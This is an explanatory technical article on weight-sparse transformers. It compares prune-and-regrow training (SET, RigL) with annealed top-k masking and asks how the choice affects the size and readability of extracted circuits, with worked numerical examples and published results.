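# Does prune-and-regrow training help or hinder circuit interpretability in weight-sparse transformers?

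## What is a weight-sparse transformer, and what counts as a circuit in one?

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model in which almost all of the weights, the learned numbers that connect one part of the network to another, are exactly zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs, build such models because a network with fewer connections should be easier to analyse. They hope to find circuits, small subnetworks that each account for one particular behaviour. The leading method for building these models comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues that was later published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

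### Why dense weights are hard to read

A transformer works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in that list is a channel. Each layer, either attention or MLP, reads from the stream and adds its results back into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads computes a query at the current token and a key and a value at every token so far, and the match between query and key sets how much of each value the head copies. Each entry of a query, key or value is an attention channel. An MLP layer handles one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each result through a nonlinear function to get the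 activations of its neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to write back to the stream.

Each of these multiplications uses a weight matrix, in which each entry sets how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every entry is nonzero, so each MLP neuron in a model with 2,048 channels reads from and writes to nearly all of them.

A second difficulty is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they serve several unrelated functions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the features share dimensions and each neuron takes part in several of them. Gao and colleagues express this idea by describing the dense model as an approximation to a much larger, untangled, sparse network. Barez and colleagues warn that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models,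 since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

One experiment shows what such packing would look like. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. This made the model's activations sparse, but not its weights. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because they built the sparse version first, the result shows what compression does to features, but doesn't establish whether neurons in ordinary models form the same way.

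Researchers disagree about how hard dense neurons are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into cleaner parts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now puts the share at about 70 percent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. In 2023, according to the same article, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7 percent of neurons in that model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture.

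There is a case for sparse weights even if every neuron in a dense model has one clear job. Explaining why a neuron fires would still mean adding up thousands of incoming weights, with no obvious place to stop. Weight sparsity sets most of those weights to zero.

### The models and the tasks

Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code, using a design based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most of their experiments use models with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. All weights and biases, including token embeddings, are subject to sparsity, and in the sparsest models about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. The number of nonzero weights is the model's L0, and their share of all weights is its density. The weight mask records which entries may be nonzero. Activations are also limited, though less strictly. At each location in the network, the model generally keeps the largest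 quarter of activations by magnitude and sets the rest to zero.

One part of the model is deliberately kept dense. It is a table of next-token scores, indexed by the latest token alone, that feeds directly into the output, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token usually follows which. The table is easy to interpret, so keeping it dense makes the model only slightly harder to read.

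The group wrote 20 small tasks to provide behaviours to explain. In each task, the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. In others, it must determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or whether a loop header needs "in" or a colon.

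### How circuit extraction works

A circuit here consists of nodes and edges, defined about as finely as the architecture allows. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight that joins two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

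Given a trained model and a task, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task when everything else is out of action. Trying all subsets is out of the question, so they learn the set by gradient descent:

1. Each node i gets a gate g, which is 1 if a learned parameter τ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The model's own weights stay as they are.
2. A node with its gate at 1 works normally. A node with its gate at 0 undergoes mean ablation: its activation stays frozen at its average over the pretraining data, x̄. In symbols, the activation x becomes g·x + (1 − g)·x̄. The frozen node still supplies its usual background level, but it carries no information about the text at hand.
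3. An optimiser adjusts the gate parameters to minimise the task loss plus a penalty proportional to the number of open gates. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.
4. When this training ends, a search by repeated halving finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. A short final fit rescales and shifts the output scores.

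A cross-entropy loss of 0.15 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent (e^−0.15) on the right answer across examples. The same gates apply to every prompt and token position, so one circuit must work for the whole task, which is harder than accounting for a single prompt. The procedure is also sensitive to its settings, which the group tuned by running 256 extraction attempts for each pairing of model and task.

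A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across the tasks. The geometric mean keeps one very large circuit from dominating the score. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, compared with an ordinary average of 505. Although the score counts edges, the optimiser penalises nodes. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to remove edges directly, but chose nodes because they are computationally simpler to handle.

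Their paper calls this procedure pruning, which is easy to confuse with weight pruning. Weight pruning changes the model itself by setting weights to zero during or after training. Circuit extraction comes afterwards, leaves the weights fixed, and switches nodes off to see which ones a task needs. A model therefore has one weight mask but a separate extracted circuit for each task.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

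The headline comparison sets a sparse model beside a dense one with about the same pretraining loss, which is the group's measure of capability. At any given task loss the sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller. Some of that gap is built into the measure: in a dense model almost any two nodes that can have a weight between them do have one, so the edge count climbs quickly as nodes survive. But the sparse circuits also pass a test in the opposite direction. When the researchers ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely. (Whether mean ablation is a strict enough test of faithfulness is a separate matter.)

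If the total number of parameters stays fixed and L0 falls, circuits get smaller but the pretraining loss gets worse. Plotting circuit size against loss for many models gives a capability-interpretability frontier, the smallest circuit size attainable at each level of loss. Changing L0 only moves a model along this frontier, but making the model wider improves the frontier itself. With L0 held constant, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. The same number of connections is then spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and training has more places to put them. The positions of the nonzero weights also hold some of what the model learns. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to specify which parameters are nonzero grows roughly as L0 times the logarithm of the total parameter count.

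Activation sparsity and the number of training tokens also affect comparisons between models on this frontier. Some activation sparsity improves the trade-off, but too much makes it worse again. Training on more tokens lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the extracted circuits larger, so two models can differ in circuit size only because they were trained on different numbers of tokens.

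Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of comparable capability. They had not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the circuit for the quotation-mark task, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. The model that contains it has more than the usual eight layers.

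Suppose the text so far is `("hello`. The tokeniser treats `("` as one token, whose embedding feeds two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. According to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the model then has to ignore the tokens in between, find the earlier mark and copy its type to the end.

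One attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector and the type classifier to predict the closing quote mark. Its key channel takes its input from the quote detector, so the key is large at the opening mark. Its query at the final token is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends from there to the opening mark. Its value channel takes its input from the type classifier, so the head passes the final token a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. The output weights turn that sign into a prediction of the matching closing mark.

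The group tested whether the query can be treated as a constant by fixing it at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), while removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147. A constant query therefore keeps more than four-fifths of what the query contributes to reducing the loss, even on text unrelated to the task.

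The four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Unlike circuit size, this comparison indicates how much the components are involved in other computations. Because only 32 edges are left over, Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without any task data to guide them.

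They were less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The one that distinguishes nested lists from flat ones averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text and then applies a threshold. From this, the group correctly predicted that the full model would close nested lists wrongly when the lists are very long, because length dilutes the average. But the six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven channels with 100 edges. The group chose all three tasks because they seemed simple and spent about a researcher-day on each, so these are favourable cases.

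Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights can be interpreted without choosing tasks first. They removed one MLP weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for the contexts where the removal changed predictions, and checked the rule on fresh text. To pass, the rule had to cover most of the weight's effect without applying nearly everywhere. In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture trained on simple stories, where 9.6 percent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. Sparse weights are easier to interpret by this test, but most still can't be described by a short rule.

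None of these comparisons varies only the method of finding the mask, so they don't show whether that method affects how small and readable the circuits are. Gao and colleagues began with a dense network and kept the largest weights as the permitted number shrank. They suspect that their method does not explore different masks as efficiently as it could. Prune-and-regrow training instead holds the network at low density and periodically removes some connections while activating the same number of others. Two models could finish with the same L0, the same width and similar loss, but have their few connections in quite different places.

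## How does prune-and-regrow training move connections?

Prune-and-regrow training, usually called dynamic sparse training, starts with a random weight mask and keeps revising it while the weights train. The two standard versions are SET (2018) and RigL (2019). They remove connections by nearly the same rule, but SET picks the replacements at random and RigL picks them by gradient.

### The loop

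Both methods repeat a short cycle:

1. Set a density for each weight matrix and choose at random which entries may be nonzero.
2. Train the active weights in the usual way for an interval of ΔT steps. All other entries stay at zero.
3. In each matrix, remove the fraction of active weights that score lowest on some measure of importance.
4. Activate the same number of absent weights.
5. Go back to step 2. Once the schedule for mask updates runs out, finish training with the mask as it stands.

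*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop for language models, replacing 20 percent of the connections every 100 training steps. Training with a static mask involves only steps 1 and 2. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that prune a dense model inherit their first mask from that model, while the first mask in this loop contains no information about the task.

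### SET

SET, short for Sparse Evolutionary Training, comes from Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable training of artificial neural networks with adaptive sparse connectivity*. Take two neighbouring layers with m and n neurons. SET connects each pair of neurons with probability

p = ε(m + n) / (m·n),

which makes the initial mask an Erdős–Rényi random graph, the simplest kind of random network. The expected number of connections is ε(m + n), so ε controls the density. With ε = 20, the value the group used for its MLPs, two layers of 1,000 neurons share about 40,000 connections out of a possible million, a density of 4 percent. If both layers double in width, the connections double to 80,000 but the possible positions quadruple, and the density falls to 2 percent.

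After each epoch (one pass through the training data), SET removes a fraction ζ (0.3 by default) of the positive weights and the same fraction of the negative weights, choosing those closest to zero. It then adds the same number of connections at random positions. After the last epoch, SET removes the weakest weights but adds none, so with the default ζ each sparse layer ends up with 30 percent fewer connections than it had during training. Comparing SET with another method at equal L0 therefore requires counting connections after this final removal.

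New connections are added at random, so all of the selection happens when connections are removed. When Mocanu and colleagues removed random connections instead of weak ones, accuracy dropped dramatically, and the network learned nothing when they removed the largest weights.

Random regrowth can still produce an orderly mask. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the connections from the input pixels began evenly spread and ended up concentrated in the centre, where the digits are. *Improving Sparse Training with RigL* (Evci and Castro, 2020) shows the same drift for RigL, in a network where each pixel started with about six connections. Pixels at the edge are nearly always blank, so a new weight attached to one learns almost nothing and is still small at the next pruning step.

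### Why an absent weight has a gradient

RigL ranks absent connections by their gradients. This works because an absent connection is a weight set to zero, and a zero weight can still have a nonzero gradient.

Let unit i receive the total input z_i = Σ_j w_ij·a_j, where a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ij is the weight from j to i. Define the error signal at i as δ_i = ∂L/∂z_i, the rate at which the loss L changes with that input. By the chain rule, summing over the examples in the batch (and, in a transformer, over token positions),

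∂L/∂w_ij = Σ δ_i·a_j.

The right-hand side does not contain the weight w_ij. Ordinary training already computes every δ_i and a_j, so computing the gradient of an absent connection takes only one more multiplication and sum. This gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero.

The formula also shows where gradient regrowth fails. If neuron i has lost all its outgoing connections, it cannot affect the loss, so δ_i = 0 and every possible incoming connection has a gradient of zero. If neuron j is inactive on the whole batch, all its possible outgoing connections have a gradient of zero too. RigL therefore has no gradient signal for reconnecting a neuron that has lost all its connections and has no bias to activate it. Random regrowth may give such a neuron one connection on each side, but if both weights start at exactly zero, both gradients are also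 zero and the neuron stays dead.

Prune-and-regrow training can leave neurons without incoming or outgoing connections. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) used RigL to train a small MNIST network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. After they removed these neurons, the network had 408 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 69.

### RigL

*Rigging the Lottery* is the paper that introduced RigL. Its removal rule ignores sign. In a layer with N possible weights and sparsity s, there are (1 − s)N active weights, and at training step t RigL removes the

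k = f(t)·(1 − s)·N

with the smallest magnitudes. It then activates the k connections with the largest gradient magnitudes among all positions outside the surviving set. That set of candidates includes the connections it has just removed, so one of them can return immediately.

New weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the model's output until training updates them. Evci and colleagues also tried random starting values and small values along the gradient, but neither did better than zero.

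The replaced fraction f shrinks along a cosine curve:

f(t) = (α/2)·(1 + cos(πt/T_end)).

RigL's defaults are α = 0.3 and an update every 100 steps, with the last update about three-quarters of the way through training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, updates stopped at step 25,000 of 32,000. The share of connections replaced at each update fell from 30 percent at the start to 15 percent at step 12,500 and almost none near step 25,000. Summing the schedule over 250 updates gives about 37 replacements for every active connection, though many of these probably involve newly added connections whose weights never grew.

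The right interval between updates depends on the batch size as well as the model. A new weight starts among the smallest in magnitude and has ΔT steps to grow before the next pruning. Evci and colleagues got their best results with 100 steps on batches of 4,096 images, or about 410,000 images between updates. Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023) later used smaller images and batches of 128 in *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*. They found that an MLP with random regrowth did best with 800 steps between updates, or about 102,000 images, and that updating every 25 steps hurt its performance.

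RigL needs the gradient of every possible weight, but only when it updates the mask. Evci and colleagues advise leaving more than 1/(1 − s) steps between updates, where s is the sparsity, so that the dense calculations take little compute relative to the sparse ones. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, which means an interval of more than 1,000 steps. At that density, with the default interval of 100 steps, RigL would need about four times the arithmetic of a static mask by Evci and colleagues' formula, but still less than one percent of the arithmetic of dense training.

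The growth rule is greedy because it picks the connections with the largest gradients on the current batch. *Dynamic Sparse Training via Balancing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2022) describes a rule that also favours exploration. On an image classifier, versions that tried more of the possible weights reached higher accuracy.

### One update by hand

Consider a matrix with four sending units (columns) and three receiving units (rows). Six of its twelve entries are active, and dots mark the absent ones:

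```
  0.9    ·   -0.2    ·
   ·    0.4    ·   -0.7
 -0.1    ·    0.5    ·
```

Suppose the batch has two examples. In one, the activations are (1, 2, 0, 1) and the error signals are (0.3, −0.1, 0.1). In the other, they are (2, 0, 1, 1) and (0.1, 0.2, −0.2). The gradient for the absent weight in row 1, column 2 is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. The same sum for every entry gives:

```
  0.5   0.6   0.1   0.4
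  0.3  -0.2   0.2   0.1
 -0.3   0.2  -0.2  -0.1
```

Let both methods replace a third of the connections, which is two.

SET treats the signs separately. Of the three positive weights it removes the smallest, 0.4, and of the three negative weights it removes the one nearest zero, −0.1. It then draws two of the eight empty positions at random. Say it draws row 2, column 3 and row 3, column 4. With new weights starting at zero, as in the version that Wu and colleagues use, and marked here with an asterisk, the result is:

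```
  0.9    ·   -0.2    ·
   ·     ·    0*   -0.7
   ·     ·    0.5    0*
```

RigL removes the two smallest magnitudes, −0.1 and −0.2, and keeps the 0.4. Among the eight positions outside the surviving set, the largest gradients are 0.6 and 0.4, both in row 1:

```
  0.9    0*    ·     0*
   ·    0.4    ·   -0.7
   ·     ·    0.5    ·
```

SET's random draw has a 1 in 28 chance of picking this same pair. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, each new weight's first step lowers the loss by about 0.1 times its squared gradient. That comes to 0.052 for RigL's two connections and 0.005 for SET's, ignoring the small changes that the removals cause.

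RigL added both new connections to the same receiving unit because the errors there were large and had the same sign in both examples. In general, RigL favors incoming connections to units with large errors and outgoing connections from units with large activations. SET adds connections without regard to errors or activations.

### Does the removal rule matter?

Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −g·w, where g is the weight's gradient, plus a remainder that grows with w². Both terms are small when w is small, which is an argument for removing small weights. Using the gradient as well might seem better, since it indicates which way training is moving the weight.

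Nowak and colleagues tested this in about 7,000 training runs, mostly on image classifiers. They compared five scores, in each case removing the weights with the lowest:

| Rule | Score for a weight w with gradient g |
|---|---|
| Magnitude (used by RigL) | \|w\| |
| SET | \|w\|, ranked separately for positive and negative weights |
| MEST | \|w\| + λ\|g\|, with λ a chosen constant |
| SNIP | \|w\|·\|g\| |
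| Reciprocal sensitivity | \|w\| / \|g\| |

Most of the rules performed similarly, but the differences grew as density fell. At densities of 0.2 and below, plain magnitude had the best average rank. SET and MEST were statistically indistinguishable from it, while the other two were clearly worse. At higher densities, reciprocal sensitivity performed best.

The group also compared which weights each rule chose at the first update, starting from identical networks. SET and plain magnitude chose mostly the same weights. They agreed on only one of the two weights in the small matrix above, but a large layer usually has similar distributions of positive and negative weights, so ranking them separately makes little difference.

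Nowak's closest analyses used densities of 0.1 and 0.2, far above 1 in 1,000, and the transformer tested was only fine-tuned. Still, the choice of removal rule seems minor. Annealed top-k training also keeps weights by magnitude, so it probably differs from SET and RigL mainly in which connections can grow and when.

### From image classifiers to language models

These methods owe their reputation to results from 2018 to 2020. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Mocanu and colleagues reached 74.8 percent accuracy with a SET network of about 279,000 weights, compared with 62.2 percent for a static mask of the same size and 68.7 percent for a dense network with 20 million weights.

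Evci and colleagues then compared methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose dense version scored 76.8 percent:

| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Small dense network with as many weights | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| SET | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Gradual pruning of a dense network | 75.6 | 73.9 |
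| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6 | 75.7 |

At normal training length, RigL beat the other sparse methods tested but not gradual pruning, which it beat only when trained for longer. When training was restarted from the solution that a static mask had reached, RigL reached a lower loss, but continued training with the static mask did not. On a small character-level language model, RigL again did worse than pruning.

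Later tests on transformers did not reproduce this ranking. Xiao and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model on web text at a density of 0.1 and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss; lower is better). The static mask scored 27.44, SET 28.96 and RigL 29.90. The three methods ranked in the same order on a 600-million-parameter Qwen model. Wu and colleagues found that SET and RigL performed about equally well, and chose SET because RigL took nearly twice as much computing to run. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that RigL did worse than a plain magnitude-pruning baseline on a 30-million-parameter Llama, whether it updated the mask every 100 steps or at every step.

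Xiao and colleagues blame much of the shortfall on loss spikes after regrowth. They trace the spikes to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, taking oversized first steps on new weights. When they eased new weights in and raised the learning rate, random regrowth reached 25.85, better than the static mask. Easing the weights in without the higher rate gave 27.67, about level with the static mask. They raised the rate only for the prune-and-regrow runs, so part of the lead over the static mask may come from the learning rate rather than from moving connections.

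## Does magnitude annealing really produce a fixed mask?

The annealed top-k training that Gao and colleagues use picks the mask again at every training step, and any absent weight can enter it. The method can therefore add connections as well as remove them, as prune-and-regrow training does. Few absent weights probably enter the mask once the model is very sparse, because each gets only one update in which to become larger in magnitude than an active weight.

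### One training step

The optimiser is AdamW, a variant of Adam. For each weight it keeps two running averages: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every entry of every weight matrix, including entries that are currently zero. If the root-mean-square size of the gradient exceeds 1, scale it down to 1.
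2. Update m and v for every entry.
3. Apply the AdamW update to every entry, which moves absent weights away from zero.
4. In each matrix, keep the k entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. (An exception spares some small weights so that no neuron or attention channel falls below four connections.)

The value of k is the same fraction of every matrix. It falls during the first part of training and then stays constant.

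This procedure doesn't store the mask. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is active, and the procedure selects the active weights again at every step. An absent weight keeps its m and v, so its recent gradients still affect its next update, but its value restarts from zero each time.

Gao and colleagues describe RigL as similar to their method, with a slightly different criterion for dropping connections. The growth rules are also close. In their method, an absent weight enters the top k because its Adam update is unusually large, while RigL activates the absent weights with the largest gradients. They suggest saving computation by spreading the choice of mask over many steps, as RigL does. This would also give new connections time to grow.

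### What it takes for a weight to return

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, AdamW changes a weight w to

w_new = w − η·( m/(√v + ε) + λ·w ),

where ε is a constant that limits the step when gradients are small. (Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.) For an absent weight, w is zero and the decay term disappears. Call the smallest magnitude that survives the cut θ. The absent weight returns only if

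η·|m| / (√v + ε) > θ.

With a learning rate of 0.01, m = 0.02, √v = 0.03 and ε = 0.1, the update is 0.01 × 0.02 / (0.03 + 0.1), or about 0.0015. If θ = 0.05, this is about 32 times too small, so the weight goes back to zero. The same thing happens at the next step if the gradient stays the same. These values are illustrative except for ε, which is the setting used in Gao et al. and is far larger than Adam's usual default.

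Under RigL, the weight would have 100 steps before the next mask update, and the same steady push would add up:

| Steps with the same push | Weight under annealed top-k | Weight under RigL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015, reset to 0 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0015, reset to 0 | 0.0031 |
| 33 | 0.0015, reset to 0 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.0015, reset to 0 | 0.15 |

The RigL weight passes the threshold after 33 steps and reaches three times the threshold after 100. Weight decay would lower the final value only from 0.154 to 0.147. A connection whose benefit builds up slowly can therefore survive under RigL but cannot survive under annealed top-k.

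The failure in this example doesn't depend on the chosen values of m and v. Gao and colleagues set the decay rates of the two averages to β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio |m|/√v then cannot exceed

(1 − β₁) / √( (1 − β₂)·(1 − β₁²/β₂) ) ≈ 1.17,

whatever the sequence of gradients. One update can move an absent weight by at most 1.17 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, no gradient could take it from zero to 0.05 in a single step.

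However, θ can fall. Once k is constant, an absent weight can enter only by displacing the smallest active one, which becomes possible when an active weight shrinks to within one update of zero. Its gradient may push it there, for instance when training is changing the weight's sign, and weight decay can also shrink it. With the group's weight decay of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.01, decay removes 0.1 percent of a weight per step. An active weight that received no gradient would take about 3,500 steps to shrink from 0.05 to 0.0015, where the absent weight in the example could replace it.

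RigL removes a set share of the active weights at each mask update, starting with the weakest, even if they are still fairly large. Annealed top-k training at constant k instead removes an active weight only when an absent weight grows larger than it in magnitude in a single step.

### Does the mask freeze?

The arithmetic suggests that the mask changes a good deal early in annealing and mostly freezes later. This is an inference, not a measurement.

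Early in annealing, the smallest surviving weights are tiny. Suppose the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. At 99 percent density, the cutoff is about 0.00025, which an update of 0.0015 easily exceeds. At 50 percent density, the cutoff is about 0.013, and the same update is only about a ninth of that. Later cuts leave only the largest weights, which raises the cutoff further.

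For a while, the learning rate makes a fixed mask less likely. Gao and colleagues multiply their ordinary schedule, a warm-up followed by a decline, by 1/√L0, so going from a dense model to 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 raises the rate about 32-fold, apart from the ordinary decline. Larger steps make it easier for absent weights to return around the end of annealing. After that, L0 is constant and the learning rate declines, so an absent weight can move less and less in one update. If the mask does freeze, it should be most rigid at the end of training.

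One early experiment hints that absent weights matter to some extent. To save memory, it kept the averages m and v only for the most important entries, using various multiples of L0 and several measures of importance. At reasonable multiples, training was always noticeably worse. If absent weights never returned, discarding their averages would have done no harm. But the harm might have come from the annealing period, when weights return more easily, or from discarding the averages of active weights.

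Measuring mask churn directly requires masks from at least two points in training, which the public release doesn't provide. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released files, lists one final checkpoint for each model, along with training metrics and code for running the models and viewing circuits. The exact training hyperparameters are marked "[todo]". According to the guide, the model with the string-closing circuit comes from an older recipe that trained it at several values of L0 at once, so this circuit, the best-known one, didn't come from exactly the procedure above.

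*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is an independent replication that includes code for training as well as analysis. It doesn't report churn, but anyone running the code could measure it by saving the mask every few hundred steps and counting the replacements.

A training method can change its mask at every step and still keep the values of masked weights. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) describes language models whose weights take only three values, with a mask that keeps six of every eight. Training recomputes the mask at each step from a full-precision copy of the weights, which masking does not alter. If masked weights also receive gradients, their values in that copy can build up over many steps. In the example above, a masked weight would cross the threshold at step 33, just as it does under RigL. According to the paper,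 the mask in a healthy run changes noticeably at first and then settles. Those changes are weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' models, because their training sets the stored weights themselves to zero. Gao and colleagues draw the same contrast with Top-KAST, an earlier method that keeps a full set of dense weights.

### The annealing schedule

Gao and colleagues lower L0 linearly from fully dense to its target over the first 50 percent of training. For their largest and sparsest models, they found that lowering it over the first 80 percent worked better. A bug made the embeddings, output weights and biases go from dense to sparse in a fairly small number of steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug hurt both capability and interpretability very slightly, so they left it in.

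When L0 falls linearly, most of the relative shrinking happens at the very end of annealing. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the model still has half its weights halfway through annealing. The last tenfold cut, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, happens in the final 1 percent of the annealing period, or about half a percent of total training time. The model then trains for the other half of the run with the resulting mask, apart from some turnover. If it is as hard for pruned weights to return as the arithmetic suggests, the final mask depends heavily on how weights happen to rank during that short period.

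The replication used an exponential schedule over the same half of training, which slightly improved the loss. If the decay runs at a constant rate, each tenfold cut on the way to 1 in 1,000 weights takes a third of the annealing period, so the remaining weights have much longer to adapt to the late cuts. The improvement in loss came from two-layer models trained on simple stories, and the post doesn't compare circuit sizes under the two schedules.

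It is unclear how much annealing helps. Gao and colleagues write that going from dense to sparse over a large part of training helps optimisation substantially, but they found no benefit unless they also scaled the learning rate by 1/√L0. They also mention that schedules that decay rapidly over the first few training steps reach a similar final test loss. They don't explain how these findings fit together. A long anneal might make training easier to tune without changing the best loss much, or the fast schedules might have worked only in some settings. They compare the fast schedules only on loss, so those schedules could have produced larger or smaller circuits.

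Gao and colleagues also tried learning which weights to keep, using a 2018 method from Louizos and colleagues. It gives each weight a random gate that can be exactly on or off, sampled so that gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates. A weight whose gate is closed keeps its value and can return at full strength when the gate reopens. On a toy language-modelling task, this method had slightly higher loss than top-k at every sparsity level. Gao and colleagues had already modified it to start sparse and to stop penalising weights below a minimum density, because otherwise training often switched off all the model's weights. Making it easy for weights to return evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this result to count against regrowth itself.

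### Starting dense is a separate difference

Unlike SET and RigL, annealed top-k training starts from a dense model and gives new connections no time to grow. These two differences are easy to confuse. The table also includes gradual pruning with nested masks, which starts from a dense model and never restores a removed weight.

| Method | Starting density | When the mask can change | Chance for a new connection to grow |
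|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | Low | Never | No new connections |
| Nested gradual pruning | Full | At each pruning stage | No new connections |
| Annealed top-k | Full | Every step | One update |
| SET | Low | After each epoch except the last, which only removes | One epoch |
| RigL | Low | Every 100 steps by default, until late in training | 100 steps by default |

If a RigL model and an annealed model had circuits of different sizes, either difference between the training methods could be the cause. Gradual pruning's lead over RigL on ImageNet is ambiguous in the same way, because gradual pruning used far more weights for much of the run.

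At the densities that matter for circuits, annealing makes far more weights available during training than RigL does. With linear annealing over half of training and a target density of 1 in 1,000, density averages about 25 percent over the run. That is about 250 times the density of a RigL model with the same target, which stays at 0.1 percent throughout. Annealing over 80 percent of training raises the average to about 40 percent. Nearly all connections train together early in an annealed run, so the first cuts act on weights that already reflect the data, whereas RigL's first mask is random.

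A study from October 2026 shows that a gradual descent can help even when no weight ever returns. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, removed weights from pretrained language models in up to 32 stages. After each stage they trained a small set of corrections to the surviving weights, equal to about 1.2 percent of the prunable weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The masks were strictly nested, so each was a subset of the one before. The group then compared this with removing all the weights at once and giving the corrections the same training budget. The scores are perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles:

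| Sparsity | Gradual | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.66 | 6.54 |
| 70% | 10.99 | 11.47 |
| 90% | 20.98 | 34.17 |

Gradual pruning had no advantage on this test at 50 percent sparsity, but it did far better at 90 percent. Four stages gave most of the gain, reaching a perplexity of 22.04. The group attributes the gap to the size of each cut, since a small set of corrections can repair a modest loss of weights but not the loss of 90 percent of them. Gao and colleagues train every weight, so an abrupt cut might hurt their models less. The results also come from single runs on pretrained dense models. Even so, they mean that a benefit from annealing isn't evidence that regrowth helps.

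The timing of the cuts mattered too. Randrianantenaina and colleagues used a cubic schedule. For a final sparsity S and P stages, the sparsity after stage i is

S_i = S·(1 − (1 − i/P)³),

which takes large cuts first and small ones later. They also made the training intervals between cuts longer as the model became sparser, from 8 steps at the start to 248 at the end. With a target of 90 percent, the model had already reached 79 percent sparsity by step 931 of 4,096. Equal intervals gave a perplexity of 23.19 instead of 20.98. This agrees with the exponential schedule in the replication, and both suggest that it is better to remove most of the weights early and spend longer close to the target. Gao and colleagues' linear schedule does the reverse.

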